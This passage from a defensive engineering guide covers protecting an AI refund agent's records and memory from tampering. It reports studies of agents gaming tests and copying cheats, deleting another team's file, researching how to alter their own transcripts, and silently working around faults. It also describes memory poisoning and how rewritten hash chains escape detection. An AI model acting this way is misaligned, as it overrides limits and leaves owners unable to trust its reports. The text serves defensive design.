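Older memories weakened the effect. In a longer test, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. The agent then followed the planted text in 0% to 5% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. With Memora, it still did so at least once in 45% of the sequences. With Letta, the rate fell to zero in this test, but it stayed at around 15% for dozens of sessions in a similar test with no earlier conversations. Yang and colleagues link this persistence to a block of core memory that Letta supplies in every session. The shop's `notes` field works the same way, so a sentence planted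 there could last a long time.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested whether planted documents, web pages and code repositories could make an assistant save a false memory about its user. GPT-5.5 saved the memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. These rates apply to agents that have already read a planted text, and the tests don't measure how often a small shop receives one.

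### Deliberate alteration

No one has directly measured how often scheduled agents alter their own state files to get around a limit. The closest evidence is about how often models cheat in general, which varies widely between models.

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both in 4.1%, Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The estimates are rough, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

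Gray Swan's percentages count tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, so they don't measure how often agents tamper with records. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The figures show that an owner can't assume every current model will respect a limit, and that the choice of model makes a large difference.

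Wu's harness provides limited but more direct evidence. Its instructions forbade the agents to edit the log of game moves, but the file system didn't prevent it. An audit of 50 runs with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found no sign of such edits. Wu also recounted the moves on 363 completed levels. The count matched on 354, and none of the nine differences had improved a score. The audit can't detect an event that was never recorded, and an agent's incentive to edit a game log differs from its incentive to edit a spending cap that blocks its task.

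*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. No agent in the listed incidents took effective steps to erase evidence from its transcripts or other logs. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents in a July incident did extensive research into altering their own transcripts, so the absence of such steps from the list is weak reassurance.

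### Fields that only the harness can write

In the example file, comments mark which fields belong to the harness. To enforce that division, the shop moves those fields into a database that the model's tools can't reach. The model gets one tool for changing the record, which accepts a ticket number, a proposed event from the table of stages, and a note:

```
record(ticket, event, note):
    save_note(ticket, note)
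    return propose(item_for(ticket), event)    # guards decide
```

The tool has no input for `spent_today`, so the model cannot pass in a different total. The harness can also recompute the total at every run from the payment provider's list, plus any payments still in progress, so that an edit to the total would last only until the next run.

This works only if the model has no other route to the database. In tests on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, *Ring-0 by Default* found that permission checks belonged to individual tools and didn't cover the whole process. So if one tool refused to change the file, another might still change it. The harness should run under a separate user account or on a separate machine, so that the operating system blocks every tool.

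Harness-only fields also can't correct the model's judgment. If the model mistakes a working lamp for a broken one, the total will be right, but the shop will still have lost $40.

### Read-only mounts and Claude's memory stores

A *mount* makes a storage area appear as an ordinary directory. If the mount is read-only, the file system rejects every write to it, regardless of the prompt. A read-only mount suits text that the model has to read but shouldn't change, such as the owner's rules.

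Anthropic's hosted agents use this design for saved notes. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a *memory store* is a collection of text documents that appears as a directory in the agent's sandbox. A session can have up to eight stores, each set to either `read_write`, the default, or `read_only`, which the file system enforces. The shop could keep its refund rules in a read-only store and the lessons about lamps in a writable one. A developer can attach stores only when creating the session, so the set stays fixed while the agent works.

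If a developer forgets to set the mode, the agent can rewrite the shop's rules by default. Read-only access also applies only to one session's mount, not the whole store. If the shop runs a second agent that answers product questions and attaches the same store with write access, text planted in that agent's mail could change the rules the refund agent reads.

A mount offers little protection if the agent can find credentials that let it change the store another way. Anthropic's earlier design kept credentials in the same container where Claude's code ran. Anthropic considered giving the agent only tokens with narrow permissions, but decided that this relied on an assumption about what Claude couldn't do with them, so it moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach. For calls to outside services, a separate program now fetches the credentials and makes the call. The refund agent's payment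 key should also be kept out of the model's reach.

### A log and a version history outside the sandbox

The agent can't rewrite a log that the harness stores elsewhere, as in Anthropic's separate session log. Many coding agents lack this protection. *Ring-0 by Default* reports that the agent program writes its own transcript and can rewrite it, and that all three tested programs resumed from a saved transcript without verifying where it came from. For the refund agent, the harness should write the log through an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them.

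An outside log doesn't prevent a bad edit to the state file, and it helps only if a person or program compares the two. A program can do this every night by adding up the day's refunds in the log, the state file and the provider's list, and alerting the owner if the totals differ. The comparison can't find an action that left no entry in any of the three, such as a promise to a customer in an email the harness didn't log.

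A version history does a similar job for notes. Every change to a document in one of Claude's memory stores creates a version that nobody can edit, with the name of the session that wrote it. The owner can see that the sentence about waiving photos came from Friday's 10:00 run. The history will not show that the sentence came from a customer's email, because the customer never wrote to the store. The owner has to open that session's transcript to find the source.

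Anthropic keeps each version for 30 days and may then delete it, although it always keeps the recent versions of a document that still exists. If ten runs a day rewrite the shop's notes, they produce about 300 versions in 30 days. An owner who discovers in February that the photo rule disappeared in December may not find the change unless the shop has exported the history. The owner can also redact an old version, for example to remove a customer's address. This deletes the content but keeps the record of who changed it and when. The agent shouldn't have permission to redact, because it could then remove evidence as well as private data.

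### Hash chains

A *hash function* H computes a checksum of a text, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find another text with the same value. A *hash chain* uses this to protect the order and content of a log. If e(i) is the i-th entry and h(0) is a fixed starting value, then

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Each hash value depends on the entry beside it and, through the previous hash value, on all the entries before it. The table shows a log with three refunds. The hash values are made up and much shorter than real ones. In the last two columns, somebody has changed the second refund from $25 to $5, which would lower the day's total by $20.

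| i | Original entry | Original h(i) | Altered entry | Recomputed h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:32, lamp, $40 | 7c1e | 9:32, lamp, $40 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:01, vase, $25 | b940 | 10:01, vase, **$5** | 2fd3 |
| 3 | 11:02, mug, $15 | 05aa | 11:02, mug, $15 | e86b |

If only the entry has changed, the check fails because the log still contains b940 and the harness computes 2fd3. But anybody who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the second and third values, which makes the altered log consistent. The harness can then detect the change only if it has kept the original latest value, 05aa, somewhere the agent can't write, and compares it with the latest value in the altered log, e86b.

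Deleting the newest entries is even simpler. Without the third refund, the log is still a valid chain, ending in b940, and only the outside copy of 05aa shows that something is missing. The harness should update the outside copy after every entry. If it sends the latest value to the owner only once a night, somebody with access to the log can rewrite the whole day's entries undetected before then.

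Like a simple checksum, a hash chain doesn't show that an entry was true, and it protects false entries as well as true ones. It also can't restore the original text, so the shop still needs a copy of the log.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks log protection on four levels. At the first, anyone can change an entry without detection. The second allows only additions, the third links the entries with hashes, and the fourth adds digital signatures, which let an outsider check the log without trusting the system that produced it. Only two of the approaches the paper surveys would reveal tampering. Signatures give no added protection against the agent if the signing key is in the agent's sandbox.

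*ElephantAgent* (2026) applies a related method to the agent's whole saved state. A separate trusted component adds a hash of each new state to an append-only ledger and signs a receipt that carries the next number in sequence. Because the numbers have no gaps, an old but intact file, which would pass an ordinary checksum, can't pass as the latest one. The guarantee depends on the trusted component working correctly, and it covers where a state came from, not whether its contents are sensible.

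### Completion marks that a test sets

The simplest protection against false claims of success is to give the agent no way to mark its own work as done. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a system in which agents improve programs and a ledger tracks each task through six states. Only events in the surrounding system can move a task from one state to another. When an agent stops, the system checks its own log for a successful attempt instead of relying on the agent's report. The call that records an attempt has no input for a score, because the ledger reads the score from the evaluator's result file. The ledger also blocks and logs any move whose conditions aren't met.

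The refund agent can follow the same rule wherever there is a record to check. The provider's confirmation already moves a refund to `paid`, and an entry in the mail server's list of sent messages proves that the agent asked for the photo. The `mark_passing` tool would apply the rule to Anthropic's feature list.

A second model that only reads the transcript is a poor substitute for such a test. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that model judges counted confident wording or a long series of actions as evidence of success. The test should check the outcome, such as the payment or the running application.

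An agent can also cheat to pass a test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The agent therefore shouldn't be able to edit the test, and some of the checks should be hidden from it. A test also can't settle a question that needs judgment, such as whether the vase in a photo is broken.

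### Labels and quarantine for text from outside

The harness knows which tool returned each piece of text, so it can attach a source before the model reads it. A note that a run bases on a customer's email might look like this:

```yaml
- text: "Customer says the owner waived the photo rule."   # model
  source: message 20977                                    # harness
  origin: outside                                          # harness
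  show_to: [ticket 1066]                                   # harness
```

The `origin` label is useful if code acts on it. A guard can keep outside text from counting as a rule or an approval, so the claim about photos remains a customer's statement. The owner's rules come only from an account the owner must log in to.

Labels are hard to preserve when a model rewrites text. Ding and colleagues list preserving provenance as one of five properties that a system should maintain whenever it processes saved state. But if a run reads three emails and the owner's rules, then writes one sentence, code can't tell which source the sentence came from. The cautious solution is to give the sentence the least trusted label of anything the run has read. Since nearly every refund run reads a customer's email, nearly all the agent's notes would then count as outside text, which is inconvenient but accurate.

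A label that only the model reads offers much less protection. Vaid ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that shared a record of their teammates' work. Some of the experiments varied only the label on a teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled "accepted", but most also copied one labeled "rejected". When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. These agents were copying a way to pass a test, which is a stronger temptation than a customer's false claim, but the result is still a good reason to remove a bad note from the prompt rather than add a warning beside it.

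*Quarantine* keeps the text out of later prompts until somebody approves it, but the note can stay in the file for the owner to examine. The `show_to` field is a milder version that limits the note to runs on the same ticket. A false claim from one customer could then affect that customer's refund, but not the refunds of customers who write later. In MemoryDojo, Graphiti retrieved the planted text least often and had one of the lowest rates of following it. This fits the reasoning above, although the memory systems also differed in other ways.

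Automatic filters can leave the owner fewer notes to check, but they miss some attacks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defenses against planted instructions only partly cover memory poisoning. *MemPoison* (2026) found that filters that inspect an entry as the agent saves it are much less effective when the attack is more complex than a single plainly false entry. A filter that examines one note at a time can't judge what several notes will mean together, so the guards on payments still have to check every refund.

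### Letting the agent propose corrections

An agent that can't edit its own record can't repair it either. Suppose a bug marks `lamp-2` as paid when the shop has refunded `lamp-1`. When the customer writes about the second lamp, the model can tell from the email and the order that the record is wrong, but the harness blocks the refund on that run and every later one. If the model could edit the list, it could fix the error in seconds. Writable notes can also be useful more generally. Anthropic reports that agents with saved memory at Rakuten, an online retailer, made 97% fewer errors on the first attempt, though the announcement doesn't give the starting rate.

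The agent doesn't need write access to report an error. It can send the harness a proposal with the evidence:

```yaml
proposal:
  change: reopen order-7731/lamp-2
  reason: "The refund on file seems to be for lamp-1."
  evidence: [message 20990, payment R-88]
```

How the harness handles a proposed change depends on who can check the claim behind it. It can look up payment R-88 with the provider, find that the payment was for the first lamp, and correct the list within the same run. It can accept a new lesson about packaging as a labeled note. A change to a rule or a spending limit goes to the owner. Only changes that go to the owner cause a real delay, and there should be few of them.

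Proposals also bring faults to the owner's attention. In Wu's harness, a planning tool crashed every time an agent used it, but the fault remained through five rounds of testing because the agents wrote their own replacements without reporting it and kept scoring well. If an agent corrected the entry for `lamp-2` without reporting it, the bug behind the error would keep producing wrong entries for other customers.

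The weak point is the owner's approval. Planted text can lead the model to make a proposal, and the model may describe it persuasively. An owner who receives twenty proposals a day, nearly all of them right, will give the next one little attention. The harness should therefore show the original email or payment record above the model's explanation, and code should approve or reject every proposal it can check.

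The harness can also apply a change immediately if it only reduces what the agent may pay, such as a report from the model that the day's spending is higher than the amount in the file or that a refund looks suspicious. A change that lets the agent pay more has to wait for a check. A false suspicion keeps money from a customer who is owed it, so the harness should send each new block to the owner the same day.
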